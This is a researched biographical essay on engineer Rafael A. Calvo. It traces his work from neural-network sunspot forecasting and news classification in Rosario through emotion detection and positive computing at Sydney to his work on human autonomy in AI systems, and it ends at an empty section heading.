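# Rafael A. Calvo: professional biography, from the University of Sydney to Imperial College London

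## Education in Argentina and early research on neural networks

Rafael A. Calvo is an engineer who studies how technology affects its users and how designers can make it support their wellbeing. He holds the Chair in Engineering Design at the Dyson School of Design Engineering, according to Imperial College London's *Professor Rafael A. Calvo*, an undated page whose newest listed paper is from 2021. His first research posts were in Rosario, Argentina. He then worked for years at the University of Sydney, as associate professor and later professor, and in 2015 the Australian Research Council awarded him a Future Fellowship, a competitive award that funds a researcher for several years. He joined Imperial in July 2019 and became Director for Research at the Dyson School, according to the undated biographical note with Calvo's *Next 20 years*. He also co-leads the Imperial spoke of the Cambridge-based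 Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the centre's undated page *Rafael Calvo*.

### Physics, philosophy and a doctorate

Calvo received his doctorate from the Universidad Nacional de Rosario in 2000. His doctoral research applied artificial intelligence to automatic document classification, such as sorting web sites, according to *Rafael Calvo*, an undated profile from CDIO, a network of engineering schools.

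Geraldine Fitzpatrick, an informatics professor who interviews academics about their working lives, spoke with Calvo in August 2016 for Changing Academic Life's *Rafael Calvo on technology and choices for mental health and well being* (2016). Her notes describe his path through physics, philosophy and computer science to cognitive computing and affective computing, which is research on computers that detect, interpret or respond to human emotion. The notes don't give degrees or dates for these fields. Calvo conceded that the stages can look disconnected, but told her "there is a very strong thread in the middle".

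His physics background, at least, is clear from his publications. In 2000 he was publishing from the Instituto de Física Rosario, which the university runs jointly with CONICET, Argentina's national research council. H. A. Ceccatto of the same institute co-wrote all the early papers described below, the first of which is about the Sun.

### Forecasting the sunspot cycle

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time. The yearly sunspot number, or Wolf number, is one of the oldest. It is an index of how many sunspots, or dark regions, there are on the Sun. Astronomers have observed sunspots by telescope since 1610, and the index rises and falls in cycles of roughly eleven years. The Australian Space Weather Forecasting Centre's *Yearly Mean Sunspot Numbers* gives the record from 1700 onward. It starts with 5, 11, 16, 23 and 36, reaches a maximum of 58 in 1705 and is back at 0 by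 1711.

Solar activity changes the orbits of satellites, so operators need forecasts of it to track satellites and estimate how long their orbits will last, as Williams explained in *Prediction of Solar Activity with a Neural Network*. Large flares, which are more likely near a solar maximum, can also disturb communications and damage electronics.

In 1995 Calvo, Ceccatto and R. D. Piacentini published "Neural network prediction of solar activity" in the *Astrophysical Journal*. A neural network is an algorithm made of many small connected units, each of which does something very simple. A unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve:

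output = s(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b a constant and s the curve. One unit can do little, but enough of them together can approximate almost any relation between inputs and output, including those that no straight line fits. This matters for sunspots because their number climbs quickly to its maximum and declines slowly, and the maximum changes from cycle to cycle. The conventional statistical approach, which multiplies each past value by a fixed number and adds the results, handles such irregularity badly. This is why Calvo and his co-authors compared their network with statistical methods.

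Before building the network, Calvo's group had to decide how many past values it needed, a number called the embedding dimension. One value is too few because the sunspot number can be nearly the same when the cycle is rising as when it is falling. It was 11 in 1701 and rose to 16 the next year, but it was 10 in 1708 and fell to 8 the next year. Adding the previous year's value separates the two cases, since the number had risen from 5 to 11 in the first and fallen from 20 to 10 in the second. But each extra input adds weights to set, and the whole record has only about three hundred yearly values to set them with. Calvo's group made its own estimate. *On forecasting the sunspot numbers*, a study by a different method, used an embedding dimension of 3 to 4 for the annual record, with two to five years between the values.

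The researchers then train the network on past data. Suppose it takes three inputs. The first example is 5, 11, 16, with 23 as the right answer; the second is 11, 16, 23, with 36 as the right answer; and so on through the record. The weights start as random numbers. For each example, the program computes the network's output, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many passes, the errors on past data are small, and the researchers can enter the latest values to forecast the next year. To forecast several years ahead, they have to feed the network's own forecasts back in as inputs, and the errors accumulate.

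The 1995 paper gave forecasts for solar cycles 22 and 23. Cycle 22 had peaked in November 1989 and was nearly over when the paper came out. Cycle 23 was the real test because it did not begin until 1996. The network's forecast for its peak was 166, but the observed peak was 121.

The solar physicist Kristóf Petrovay made that comparison in *Solar Cycle Prediction* (2010) and repeated it in the updated review, *Solar cycle prediction* (2019). The forecast was about 37% too high. Petrovay was also unimpressed by the group's report that the network had got some earlier cycles right. He called this "postdiction" because the answers were already known, and success on them had not carried over to the cycle being forecast.

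(A reader who looks up cycle 23 today may find a peak of 180.3, in the table kept by SIDC, the sunspot data centre in Brussels. On its face this would make 166 a slight underestimate. But the table uses a newer version of the sunspot number with a different scale, and Calvo's forecast belongs to the old one.)

Most forecasters, like Calvo, overestimated cycle 23. Echer, Rigozo and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction of solar activity on the basis of spectral characteristics*, compared sixteen forecasts, including their own, with the observed yearly peak of 119.6 in 2000. All sixteen were too high. One was 166.2, almost exactly Calvo's figure, and the highest was 220. The two closest, 122 and 125, appeared in 2001 and 2004, after the maximum had passed. A panel convened by the US agencies NASA and NOAA had agreed on 160, give or take 30, which would have made the cycle one of the largest on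 record.

Many other reputable forecasts failed along with the 1995 one, but it was still on the high side for a neural network forecast. The panel's summary, which the European Space Agency reproduces on its space weather server, gave a representative value of 140 for neural networks, in a range from 110 to 170. Later neural network forecasts were not reliably better. Petrovay judged one for cycle 24 to be as far off as Calvo's had been for cycle 23.

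Petrovay credits Calvo and his co-authors with the first use of a neural network to predict sunspot numbers. This seems to be wrong, because Koons and Gorney published a neural-network forecast of the sunspot maximum in 1990, and Andreas Weigend and colleagues worked on the same sunspot record over the next two years. Both editions of Petrovay's review recommend Calvo's paper as an introduction to the method.

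The Rosario group continued working on the problem without Calvo in *Predictions of the maximum amplitude for solar cycle 23* (Verdes, Parodi and Granitto, 2000), with Ceccatto and Piacentini among the co-authors. This time they predicted the peak from how sharply the smoothed sunspot curve bends at the minimum of a cycle, which correlated at about 0.92 with the height of the maximum that followed. They still used the neural network for the years around the peak and the decline after it.

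Calvo returned to time series in a book chapter on climate. In *Neural Network Analysis of Time Series*, Calvo, Navone and Ceccatto (2000) applied networks to the yearly sunspot number and to the record of summer monsoon rainfall over India. Statisticians often test new techniques on these two records, so the results were easy to compare with older ones. They concluded that networks could "advantageously substitute conventional methods" for such data and were promising for climate prediction. In the same year, the yearly sunspot number peaked at about 120, well below the 166 that the earlier network had predicted, which is a reason to read "promising" with some caution.

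### Teaching a computer to sort documents

By then he worked mainly on text. In document classification, a program trains on documents that people have already sorted, then assigns each new document to one or more fixed categories. The obvious use is a newspaper archive, where staff otherwise have to file every article by hand.

The first step is to turn text into numbers. Cerviño Beresi, García Adeva and colleagues (2004), in *Automatic Classification of News Articles in Spanish*, a paper of which Calvo was a co-author, show this with three tiny documents:

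1. "Instituto de Física Rosario"
2. "Laboratorio de Física"
3. "El laboratorio de física queda en el 2do piso" (the physics laboratory is on the second floor)

The program first deletes words such as *de*, *el* and *en*, which carry little information. Six terms remain: *instituto*, *física*, *rosario*, *laboratorio*, *queda* and *piso*. Each document becomes a row of six digits, with 1 where the term occurs and 0 where it does not. The second document is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The rows leave out word order and grammar, on the assumption that the terms alone keep enough meaning to sort the documents.

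A real archive has tens of thousands of terms, and each of them would be one more input to a neural network. Most have to go. A common way to choose is the χ² (chi-squared) statistic, which measures how strongly a term and a category go together:

χ² = N(AD − CB)² / [(A + C)(B + D)(A + B)(C + D)]

N is the total number of documents. A is the number of documents in the category that contain the term, B the number outside the category that contain it, C the number in the category without it, and D the number outside the category without it. Suppose, as in the paper's example, that the second and third documents belong to a category and the first does not. *Laboratorio* occurs only in the second and third, so A = 2, B = 0, C = 0 and D = 1, and χ² is 3. *Piso* occurs in only one of those two and scores 0.75, so a program that had to drop one of the words would drop *piso*.

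Each term has a separate score for every category, however, and the program must combine these into a single ranking. In the year of Calvo's doctorate, Calvo and Ceccatto (2000) published a study in *Intelligent Data Analysis* of how different ways of averaging these scores affect a network. If common categories count for more in the average, most of the words kept will be ones that identify those categories. They also examined a problem they thought earlier studies had not properly addressed. Training starts from random weights, so the same network trained twice can give different results, and a small lead over a rival method may be luck. Finally, they compared networks, some much larger than those in earlier studies of the kind, with the best methods then available.

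The 2004 paper put networks to a harder test. Its material was an archive of about 75,000 articles from 1991 in *La Capital*, Rosario's local newspaper, which people had already sorted into 19 categories. The categories were wildly uneven: *ovación*, the sports section, had more than 22,000 articles and *arte* had 20. The researchers therefore kept ten categories, took the same number of articles from each, and compared three methods:

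- Multinomial Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in each category and then treats the words of a new article as independent pieces of evidence.
- k-nearest neighbours finds the most similar articles in the training set, here 33 of them, and goes by their categories.
- The neural networks had 100, 500 or 1,000 units in their middle layer.

The researchers trained each method on 80% of the articles and had it sort the remaining 20%, and they repeated this five times. They scored the results by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of articles put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of a category's articles that the method finds). Naive Bayes scored 0.87, nearest neighbours between 0.77 and 0.80, and the neural networks about 0.70. Giving the networks ten times as many units made almost no difference. In the category *compuser*, the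 networks scored below 0.60, compared with 0.91 for Naive Bayes.

The technique behind Calvo's early papers did poorly against Naive Bayes, but the results may overstate the gap. The researchers had chosen the ten categories by running Naive Bayes on the archive and keeping those that were easiest to predict with it. Naive Bayes might well have won without this advantage, but the experiment cannot show by how much. Calvo and his co-authors called the study preliminary and planned to try further methods on the same articles.

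### Carnegie Mellon and consulting

Calvo also worked in the United States at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute, which studies how computers can process human language. The CDIO profile, the University of Sydney's *Rafael Calvo* (from about 2019) and CogX's *Rafael Calvo* (a speaker's biography for a technology festival) all mention the appointment. None gives the years or his position, so it is unclear whether he went before or after finishing his doctorate.

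His work as an internet consultant is just as hard to date, because the same profiles list projects in Argentina, Brazil, the United States and Australia without naming clients or giving years. By August 2004 he had a University of Sydney address, which he used on the *La Capital* paper while Ceccatto was still in Rosario.

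## University of Sydney: software engineering, learning technology and emotion detection

Calvo was at the University of Sydney by 2004, though his biographies don't give the year he arrived. In 2010 he was a senior lecturer in the School of Electrical and Information Engineering and directed its Learning and Affect Technologies Engineering group, or Latte, according to the author note in Calvo and D'Mello's *Affect Detection* (2010). He then became an associate professor, the title the publisher of *The Oxford Handbook of Affective Computing* still gave him when the book came out in January 2015. He was a professor by that September, when he gave the talk recorded in MIT Media Lab's *Rafael Calvo on Positive Computing Part 1*, so he was probably promoted in late 2014 or in 2015, the year of his Future Fellowship.

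He also ran the Software Engineering Group, which designs systems to support wellbeing in mental health, medicine and education. His University of Sydney profile lists him as the group's director, while an undated profile in *Teacher* magazine lists him as co-director, so he may have shared the post for part of the time.

Calvo spent sabbaticals at the University of Memphis and at Cambridge, according to CDIO. His profiles don't give a date for the Memphis visit. Sidney D'Mello, his main collaborator on emotion detection, finished a doctorate at Memphis in 2009 and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher.

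### Analysing what students write

Much of Calvo's early work at Sydney was on software for teaching. *Informing eLearning software development processes with the student experience of learning* draws on studies he co-wrote between 2004 and 2006. It describes how Sydney's developers planned their applications using evidence about students' experience of learning. The developers adapted the spiral method, in which a team builds software in repeated rounds and revises its plans after each one.

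Calvo continued his work on text from Rosario in two papers from a 2010 conference on educational data mining. The first, *Sentiment Analysis in Student Experiences of Learning* (Kim and Calvo, 2010), used 2,940 written comments from student course evaluations. A university that collects thousands of these comments needs a way to sort them, and the aim was to have a program decide whether each one was positive or negative.

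They compared two ways of doing this. The categorical model used five emotions and counted joy and surprise as positive and anger, fear and sadness as negative. A lexicon called WordNet-Affect supplied words for each emotion. Simple matching against such a list fails when a student writes "hopeless" and the list has only "despair", so Kim and Calvo tried two techniques that compress a large table of words and documents into a few dimensions. Words that tend to occur in the same documents end up close together, even if they never occur side by side. One technique was latent semantic analysis. The other, non-negative matrix factorization, allows no negative numbers in the compressed table. The usual measure of how close a comment is to an emotion is the cosine of the angle between them:

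cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the list of numbers for the comment and b is the list for the emotion. The value is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The dimensional model used ANEW, a list of English words that many volunteers had rated for how pleasant they are, how arousing they are, and how much in control they make a person feel. A program can average the ratings of the words in a comment to place it in a three-dimensional space. The model did not initially use emotion words.

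*Emotion Mining from Student Comments* (2018) lists the simpler methods used for comparison, including one that always guesses the most common class and one that only looks for emotional keywords. The factorization version and the dimensional model did better than the baseline, although neither used grammar. The choice of emotions is more doubtful, because surprise counts as positive and a student who writes that the exam surprised them is unlikely to be praising it.

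For the second paper, *Process Mining to Support Students' Collaborative Writing* (2010), Southavilay, Yacef and Calvo collected documents that groups of undergraduates had written together. They used process mining, which reconstructs how people carry out a task from a log of events. A shared document doesn't come with a useful log, because its history shows only when text changed and by how much. The researchers therefore wrote rules of thumb to work out how each revision changed the meaning of the text, and inferred from this what the group was doing at the time. For example, a revision that introduces several new topics is probably part of drafting, while one that changes the wording but not the topics is more likely to be editing. The resulting sequence of activities serves as the log, which process mining can search for patterns.

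They wanted to know how a group's process correlates with the quality of its final document. The study was a pilot to evaluate the heuristics and illustrate the technique, so it can't establish whether groups that work in a certain order write better essays. *Comprehensive Computational Support for Collaborative Learning from Writing* (Reimann, Calvo and colleagues, 2010) described the first tools from the same project. In *The use of text and process mining techniques*, Calvo, Aditomo and colleagues (2012) used the approach to study how feedback affects the way students write.

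### How a computer detects emotion

Affective computing took its name from a 1997 book by Rosalind Picard of MIT, who distinguished systems that detect a user's emotions, systems that express what a person would take for emotion, and systems that feel emotions. Calvo and D'Mello reviewed the work on detection, reasoning that a computer can't respond to a state it hasn't sensed. For example, they argued that teaching software should keep a student more motivated if it detects the student's frustration than if it ignores it.

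To build an emotion detector, researchers record people, label the recordings with emotions, reduce each recording to a set of numbers called features, and train a program to predict the labels from the features. They then test the program on recordings they kept out of training.

For example, D'Mello and his colleague Art Graesser used a thin pad of pressure sensors on a chair to record how students sat during a learning task. A program learned to tell each of five states from a neutral one, using features such as the average pressure, the size and direction of its changes, and how patches of pressure moved. Its accuracy was 73% for boredom, 72% for confusion, 70% for delight, 83% for flow (absorbed engagement) and 74% for frustration, compared with 50% for guessing.

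Most emotion detection researchers have studied the face. The standard method for coding expressions divides them into "action units", which are independent movements of parts of the face, and links combinations of these to six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. A trained person needs about an hour to code one minute of video, so researchers want to automate the coding. But Calvo and D'Mello reviewed 29 face-based systems from an earlier survey and found that about half relied on posed expressions and only six could run in real time.

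Voice detectors mostly measure how someone speaks, not the words they use. Pitch is the most reliable clue, and it indicates arousal, or how calm or excited the speaker is. Sadness, anger and fear are the easiest emotions to recognise from the voice, and disgust is the hardest. Accuracy is somewhat lower than for the face, but 16 of 19 voice systems had been trained on spontaneous speech, so they were closer to practical use.

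Signals from the body include heart rate, muscle activity and the electrical conductivity of the skin, which changes with sweat. Calvo had some experience in this area, having co-written a 2008 paper on video games controlled through a brain-computer interface (listed in the bibliography *Rafael A. Calvo*). These signals vary from person to person, so an accurate system has to adjust its model to each user. The sensors can also be a nuisance to wear, and movement makes the signal noisy.

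The simplest programs for detecting emotion in text count words from a dictionary. Others compare whole passages with emotion words, much as Kim and Calvo did. In one study of 200 blogs, this comparison worked for fear and joy but failed for six other emotions, including anger and sadness. Calvo and D'Mello considered it an open question whether the technique was useful for detecting emotion.

Combining several of these signals can make a system more accurate. Researchers can merge the raw signals, merge the features extracted from them, or classify each signal separately and combine the results. In one study of eight acted emotions, a program was right 48.3% of the time from the face, 57.1% from speech, 67.1% from gestures and 78.3% from all three. The gain was much smaller in a study of children's interest in a computer game, where accuracy was 82% with posture alone and 86% with the full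 set of signals. Actors make the face, voice and hands express the same emotion, but in ordinary life these signals often don't match.

### The problem with the labels

All of these percentages measure agreement with labels that people supplied. Students who report their own feelings may leave out the ones they weren't aware of. Observers can see only the expression, and the link between expression and feeling is weaker than most people assume. Calvo and D'Mello cited meta-analyses that found only small to medium correlations between people's facial expressions and the feelings they reported. A program that agrees perfectly with the observers could therefore still be wrong about what the person feels.

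Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If a detector matches the labels 73% of the time and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.23 / 0.5, or 0.46. By the usual convention, 0.4 to 0.6 is fair, 0.6 to 0.75 is good and anything higher is excellent. Calvo and D'Mello rated the performance of emotion detectors outside the laboratory as between poor and fair. They also doubted that the convention suits emotions, because it assumes that each case has a clear answer. They thought detectors would probably never be perfectly accurate, and wrote that "there is no objective gold standard".

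The choice of labels was also in dispute. Psychologists disagree about whether anger and happiness are distinct states or only names for regions in a continuous space of pleasantness and arousal. Even if the six basic emotions are real, they seem to matter little in a study session of half an hour to two hours, where students are more often confused, bored or frustrated. This raises doubts about the labels in Kim and Calvo's paper of the same year, since all five come from the basic six. The review listed problems that the field, "including our own research", had not adequately addressed.

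Many computer scientists had avoided debates about theories of emotion and concentrated on building systems. Calvo and D'Mello thought this had worked in the short term because it produced prototypes quickly. But they argued that every detector already contains a theory of emotion, whether or not its designers chose one, and that engineers should therefore learn the psychology. The University of Colorado's page for their review lists 1,064 citations.

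### The Oxford Handbook

Calvo and D'Mello then edited *The Oxford Handbook of Affective Computing* with Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who had been the journal's editor for their review, and Arvid Kappas, a psychologist at Jacobs University in Bremen. Its 41 chapters, in five sections, range from history and theory to applications such as games, robotics and autism research.

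The four editors wrote the introduction together. Calvo also wrote a chapter alone, on reflective writing software that takes account of the writer's emotions, and co-wrote two others, on research tools and on cyberpsychology. Labels are a prominent topic in the book, with separate chapters on collecting emotional data, provoking emotions in the laboratory and paying crowds of online workers for annotation. In another chapter, *Machine Learning for Affective Computing*, Kapoor lists data collection and annotation among the ways emotion recognition differs from ordinary machine learning.

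### Feedback for medical students

A later project charted students' behaviour without labelling emotions. Medical students have to learn how to talk to patients, and part of the skill is nonverbal. Tutors can watch a video and note every nod and frown, but Liu, Scott and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *EQClinic* that this takes too long for a whole class. Their platform, EQClinic, lets a student hold a video consultation with a simulated patient, a person trained to play the part. The software then charts the student's nods, smiles, frowns, gestures, posture, volume, pitch and share of the talking, and the student draws conclusions from the charts and the patient's comments.

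Liu, Lim and colleagues (2016), in *A Web-Based Telehealth Training Platform Incorporating Automated Nonverbal Behavior Feedback*, tested it in a randomized crossover trial, with Calvo as the last author. They divided 268 second-year students at an Australian medical school at random into group A (133) and group B (135). The trial took thirteen weeks:

| Weeks | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
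| 1–5 | EQClinic consultation | No access |
| 6–7 | First face-to-face consultation | First face-to-face consultation |
| 8–11 | No access | EQClinic consultation |
| 12–13 | Second face-to-face consultation | Second face-to-face consultation |

Tutors who didn't know which group a student was in scored the face-to-face consultations from 4 to 16.

The first of these gives the clearest comparison, because only group A had used the platform by then. Group A averaged 13.02 and group B 12.58, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .08). The 33 students in group A who had looked at their automated feedback averaged 13.21, significantly higher than group B's average (P = .04). But those students chose to look at it and may simply have been more diligent. They did not score significantly higher than the group A students who hadn't looked.

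Group B's average rose to 13.53 at the second consultation, after its turn on the platform (P = .005), while group A's hardly changed. The researchers describe this as a paired test, which compares each student's second score with their first, but the figures don't fit that description. The earlier average is for all 107 group B students who came to the first consultation, the later one is for only 30, and the reported 48 degrees of freedom are too many for 30 pairs. The test seems to have compared two different sets of students, in which case some of the rise may come from who turned up the second time. The two groups did not differ significantly at the second consultation, and looking at the feedback made no significant difference in group B.

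Liu and colleagues concluded that EQClinic was useful for training. They acknowledged that they had no scores from before the trial, that only 30% of students completed every part, and that they couldn't tell which component had helped. The results are compatible with a small benefit from practising with a simulated patient, but the evidence that the automated charts added anything is weak.

### Awards and editorial posts

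By 2010, Calvo had three teaching awards and was a Senior Member of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers. He had five teaching awards by the time of the CDIO profile. According to the Australian Academy of Science's biography, the five were for his work on learning technologies, but none of these sources names the awards.

In the same year he was an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*, a new journal whose first issue included his review with D'Mello. He later held the same post at *IEEE Transactions on Learning Technologies* and, by September 2015, at *JMIR Human Factors*, which covers the design of health technology. By about 2019 he had left both IEEE journals but still worked for *JMIR Human Factors*.

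## Positive computing and the work with Dorian Peters and Richard Ryan

At Sydney, Calvo went from detecting users' emotions to asking whether technology makes their lives better. He worked on this with Dorian Peters, then a user experience designer in the university's Faculty of Education and Social Work. They called the field positive computing and defined it as the research and design of technology that supports psychological wellbeing and human potential. Tomas Sander had suggested the term in a 2011 book for psychologists.

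Calvo and Peters made the case briefly in "Promoting Psychological Wellbeing", a 2013 opinion piece in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*. Its author note lists Calvo as a visiting professor at Cambridge, so his sabbatical there was probably around that time. MIT Press published their book, *Positive Computing*, in November 2014.

### The case for designing for wellbeing

Calvo and Peters argued that engineers measure productivity, computing power, security and cost because these are easy to count, and that designers try to improve them on the assumption that people will be happier as a result. They regarded these measures as proxies for wellbeing, like the wealth that governments and businesses use, and noted that once a society has met its modest needs, more wealth doesn't make it much happier. In thirty years, computers had come to fill most of people's waking moments. If the engineers'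 proxies were good, people should have become far happier, but Calvo and Peters saw no sign of this. They concluded that designers should measure wellbeing and design for it directly.

This argument has a gap, which Calvo and Peters partly acknowledged. People may return to much the same level of happiness whatever happens to them, in which case designing for wellbeing would work no better than designing for productivity. Or computers may do a lot of good that other changes cancel out. They wrote only that they "can't help but suspect" that technology could do better.

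They also had to say what wellbeing is. Hedonic wellbeing is pleasure and positive emotion, which designers already tried to provide. Eudaimonic wellbeing also depends on personal development and reaching one's potential, and engineers had paid little attention to it. Calvo and Peters described three ways to build support for wellbeing into software:

- Preventative design treats harm to wellbeing as an error. If an evaluation found that part of Facebook's interface encouraged bullying, for example, the company would redesign it.
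- Active design adds a feature that promotes wellbeing to an ordinary product, such as a "thanks" button, because expressing gratitude makes people feel better.
- Dedicated design produces software whose whole purpose is wellbeing, such as a mindfulness app.

Most existing examples were dedicated apps, which reach only the people who look for them. Calvo and Peters therefore expected the largest benefits to come if companies such as Microsoft, Facebook and Apple tested their everyday products for effects on wellbeing.

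According to the Wellcome Collection's catalogue, the book has chapters on positive emotions, motivation, self-awareness, mindfulness, empathy and compassion, and ends with one on caveats. Guest experts, including the design researcher Don Norman and the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, contributed short sidebars. By then Calvo directed a Positive Computing Lab at Sydney, with Peters as its creative leader. Calvo told Bushell-Embling (2015), in *Technology should make users happier, boffins say*, that technologists had spent thirty years trying to raise performance and productivity, and that it was time to "move on from that".

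### The Future Fellowship

Calvo's Future Fellowship paid for this programme. The Australian Research Council's *ARC Future Fellowships* record lists the fellowship as grant FT140100824, worth 700,452 Australian dollars, from 2015 to December 2018. The project was to bring together experts in psychology, technology and policy, and develop methods that would let future technologies improve health, performance and quality of life "for all Australians". According to the project summary, the design of apps and social media can affect cyberbullying, depression and resilience.

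These aims are very broad, and the summary doesn't include a way to tell whether the project achieved them. In the fellowship's last year, Calvo and Peters proposed a set of measures in a paper with the psychologist Richard Ryan.

### Ryan and the three psychological needs

In the 1970s and 1980s, Ryan and Edward Deci developed self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that ties wellbeing to three basic psychological needs. By the time he wrote with Calvo and Peters, Ryan was at the Australian Catholic University and had applied the theory to video games. Calvo brought engineering to the collaboration, and Peters brought design practice. According to the undated website Positive Computing, Peters leads research at Cambridge on design for psychological health and the ethical design of AI interfaces.

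Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, were frank about the shortcomings of earlier work, including the 2014 book. It had given designers many factors to think about, but nobody had worked out which design features would support them. Nor could designers use any of the existing frameworks to tell healthy engagement from addiction. Ryan's theory offered a much shorter list:

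- **Autonomy** is acting willingly, in line with one's own goals and values.
- **Competence** is feeling able and effective.
- **Relatedness** is feeling connected to other people.

Autonomy in this sense differs from independence. A patient who trusts a doctor and gladly leaves a decision to her is acting autonomously. Someone who has to manage a dozen privacy settings they would rather leave to somebody else has more control but less autonomy.

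A basic need must be rewarding in itself, and across cultures and ages, meeting it must help people flourish and failing to meet it must harm them. According to Peters and colleagues, popularity fails this test because people want it for the relatedness and competence it brings. They similarly described compassion, the subject of a chapter in the 2014 book, as a result of meeting the three needs. They also argued that designers can't support these needs too much, since nobody wishes to be less competent or feels "too willing" to act.

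The theory also distinguishes controlled motivation, when people act because of pressure, guilt, rewards or penalties, from autonomous motivation, when they enjoy an activity or believe in its purpose. This matters for the many apps that award points and badges. Deci, Ryan and a colleague had analysed 128 studies and found that rewards for doing or completing a task reduced people's interest in the task itself, whereas positive feedback increased it. In a separate experiment, researchers switched a feature that supported autonomy on and off in an exercise game. Players enjoyed the game more and were keener to play again with the feature on, and their feelings of autonomy accounted for the difference.

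### METUX and its six spheres

A game can meet a player's needs so well that the player neglects friends and work. The three needs alone don't explain how this can be bad for someone, so Peters and colleagues also asked where in a person's experience each need is met or frustrated. Their model, METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), has six spheres:

| Sphere | What researchers ask | Proposed measure |
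| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | Do people take up the technology willingly, and do they expect to be able to use it? | ACTA, a new questionnaire |
| Interface | Do the controls and displays support the needs? | TENS-Interface |
| Task | Do single activities, such as counting steps, support them? | TENS-Task |
| Behaviour | Does the technology support them in the wider activity, such as exercise? | A questionnaire for that activity |
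| Life | Does it support them in the user's life as a whole? | TENS-Life and general wellbeing scales |
| Society | How does it affect everyone, including people who don't use it? | Population surveys, such as the Flourishing Scale |

TENS stands for Technology-based Experience of Need Satisfaction. Peters and colleagues adapted the interface and task questionnaires from one that Ryan had helped to develop for video games. TENS-Life includes an item on whether users spend more time on the technology than they think they should, which can reveal compulsive use.

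Suppose a woman buys a fitness tracker because she wants to get fitter. She chose the device herself, so adoption supports her autonomy, which it would not if her employer had made her wear one. The interface is clear, and she soon feels competent at using it. The task of counting steps causes problems, because the device sets a target of 10,000 a day, which she can't reach, and shows her every evening that she has failed. In the behaviour sphere, she may exercise more but enjoy it less, because she walks to raise her step count. In her life as a whole, she may feel healthier, or she may feel guilty and give up evenings with friends to finish her steps. Society benefits if the population exercises more, but abusive labour practices in the supply chain would harm people who never wear the device.

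If researchers asked her only about the interface, they would conclude the tracker was good for her. Some evidence suggests that this pattern is real. In a 2017 study by Kerner and Goodyear, adolescents wore Fitbits for eight weeks, and their need satisfaction and autonomous motivation fell significantly. In focus groups, they described short bursts of motivation that came from competition, guilt and internal pressure.

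### Human autonomy in AI systems

Calvo, Peters and Ryan next focused on human autonomy. They wrote an input paper for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, *Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (2018), and then a longer book chapter with the philosopher Karina Vold, *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems* (2020). Engineers had mostly thought about the autonomy of machines. When the four authors searched a large computing library for "autonomy", 90 of the 100 most cited papers were about machines.

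Their argument has four premises:

1. People act autonomously when they act willingly, in ways that they endorse or would endorse.
2. People need autonomy to be well. In workplaces, classrooms, clinics and sport, those who feel more of it persist longer, perform better and report greater wellbeing.
3. Technology shapes what people see, want and do, so designers affect users' autonomy whether they mean to or not.
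4. A platform that sells advertising earns its money from users' attention. If manipulating or misleading users holds their attention for longer, the platform profits from it.

Calvo and colleagues inferred from the fourth premise that such a platform's algorithms are not impartial extensions of the user's will, because they also represent advertisers' interests. They concluded from all four premises that designers of responsible AI have an ethical duty to support human autonomy. They also argued that an analysis must cover at least the six spheres of METUX, because a product can support autonomy in one sphere and undermine it in another. The fourth premise is much weaker for services funded by subscription, a business model that the chapter mentions as an alternative.

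Their main example is YouTube's recommendation system. A user likes a video with slightly bigoted content, and the system, which is designed to keep people watching, recommends similar videos, some more extreme. Each video has thousands of likes, but largely because the system showed it to people who were likely to approve. The user comes to believe that a marginal opinion is normal, and may upload similar videos, since the system will show them to a friendly audience.

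Calvo and colleagues argued that the system must choose the user's options because it can't show everything, and that its effects extend beyond YouTube. They were answering a possible argument that all this is good for autonomy, since producers post what they want and the people their videos would offend seldom see them. The spheres helped them separate the effects. In the interface, videos play automatically unless the user turns the feature off. In the behaviour sphere, a student who came to watch a lecture sees a tempting recommendation and forgets the lecture. In the life sphere, some people earn a living from YouTube, while others can't stop watching it. For society, the chapter lists new ways for people to organise and the rapid spread of disinformation.

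The chapter lists places to look for harm, but it contains no viewing data, so it can't establish how often recommendations lead anyone to extreme views. Calvo and Peters disclosed that they had been paid to train staff at Google, which owns YouTube, in wellbeing-supportive design. Ryan disclosed that he had co-founded Immersyve, a firm that assesses motivation. An undated page at Ewha Womans University, *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems*, records 123 Scopus citations for the chapter.

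### Feeling autonomous and being autonomous

People can feel free while somebody manipulates them, so a theory built on feelings of autonomy may miss what matters. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) distinguish feeling autonomous from being autonomous, which they define as being able to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own. This requires competence, such as the ability to plan and control oneself, and authenticity, which means that nobody has distorted one's values. They cite the 2020 chapter as work on the psychological need to feel autonomous, which they treat as a different subject.

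They also explain how the feeling of autonomy can mislead even when no one is deceiving the user. AI tools seldom warn their users when they are failing. A doctor who uses such a tool to make diagnoses may feel certain and work fluently while her decisions fail to serve her own aims, and she would probably still score well on a questionnaire about autonomy.

A defender of self-determination theory can point to the words "would endorse" in the first premise. Calvo and colleagues conceded that a YouTube user who doesn't know about the bias "is likely to feel highly autonomous during the interaction". But if the user would object after learning how the system chose the videos, the endorsement is not genuine. The chapter also lists the absence of deception as a requirement for autonomy, separate from willingness and the absence of pressure.

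I think this reply successfully defends the definition but not the questionnaires, which still record only how people feel. To measure autonomy in the fuller sense, researchers would have to tell users how a system works and then ask whether they still endorse using it. The doctor is a harder case because nobody has deceived her. She might keep endorsing the tool simply because she can't see its mistakes.

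### Who decides what wellbeing is?

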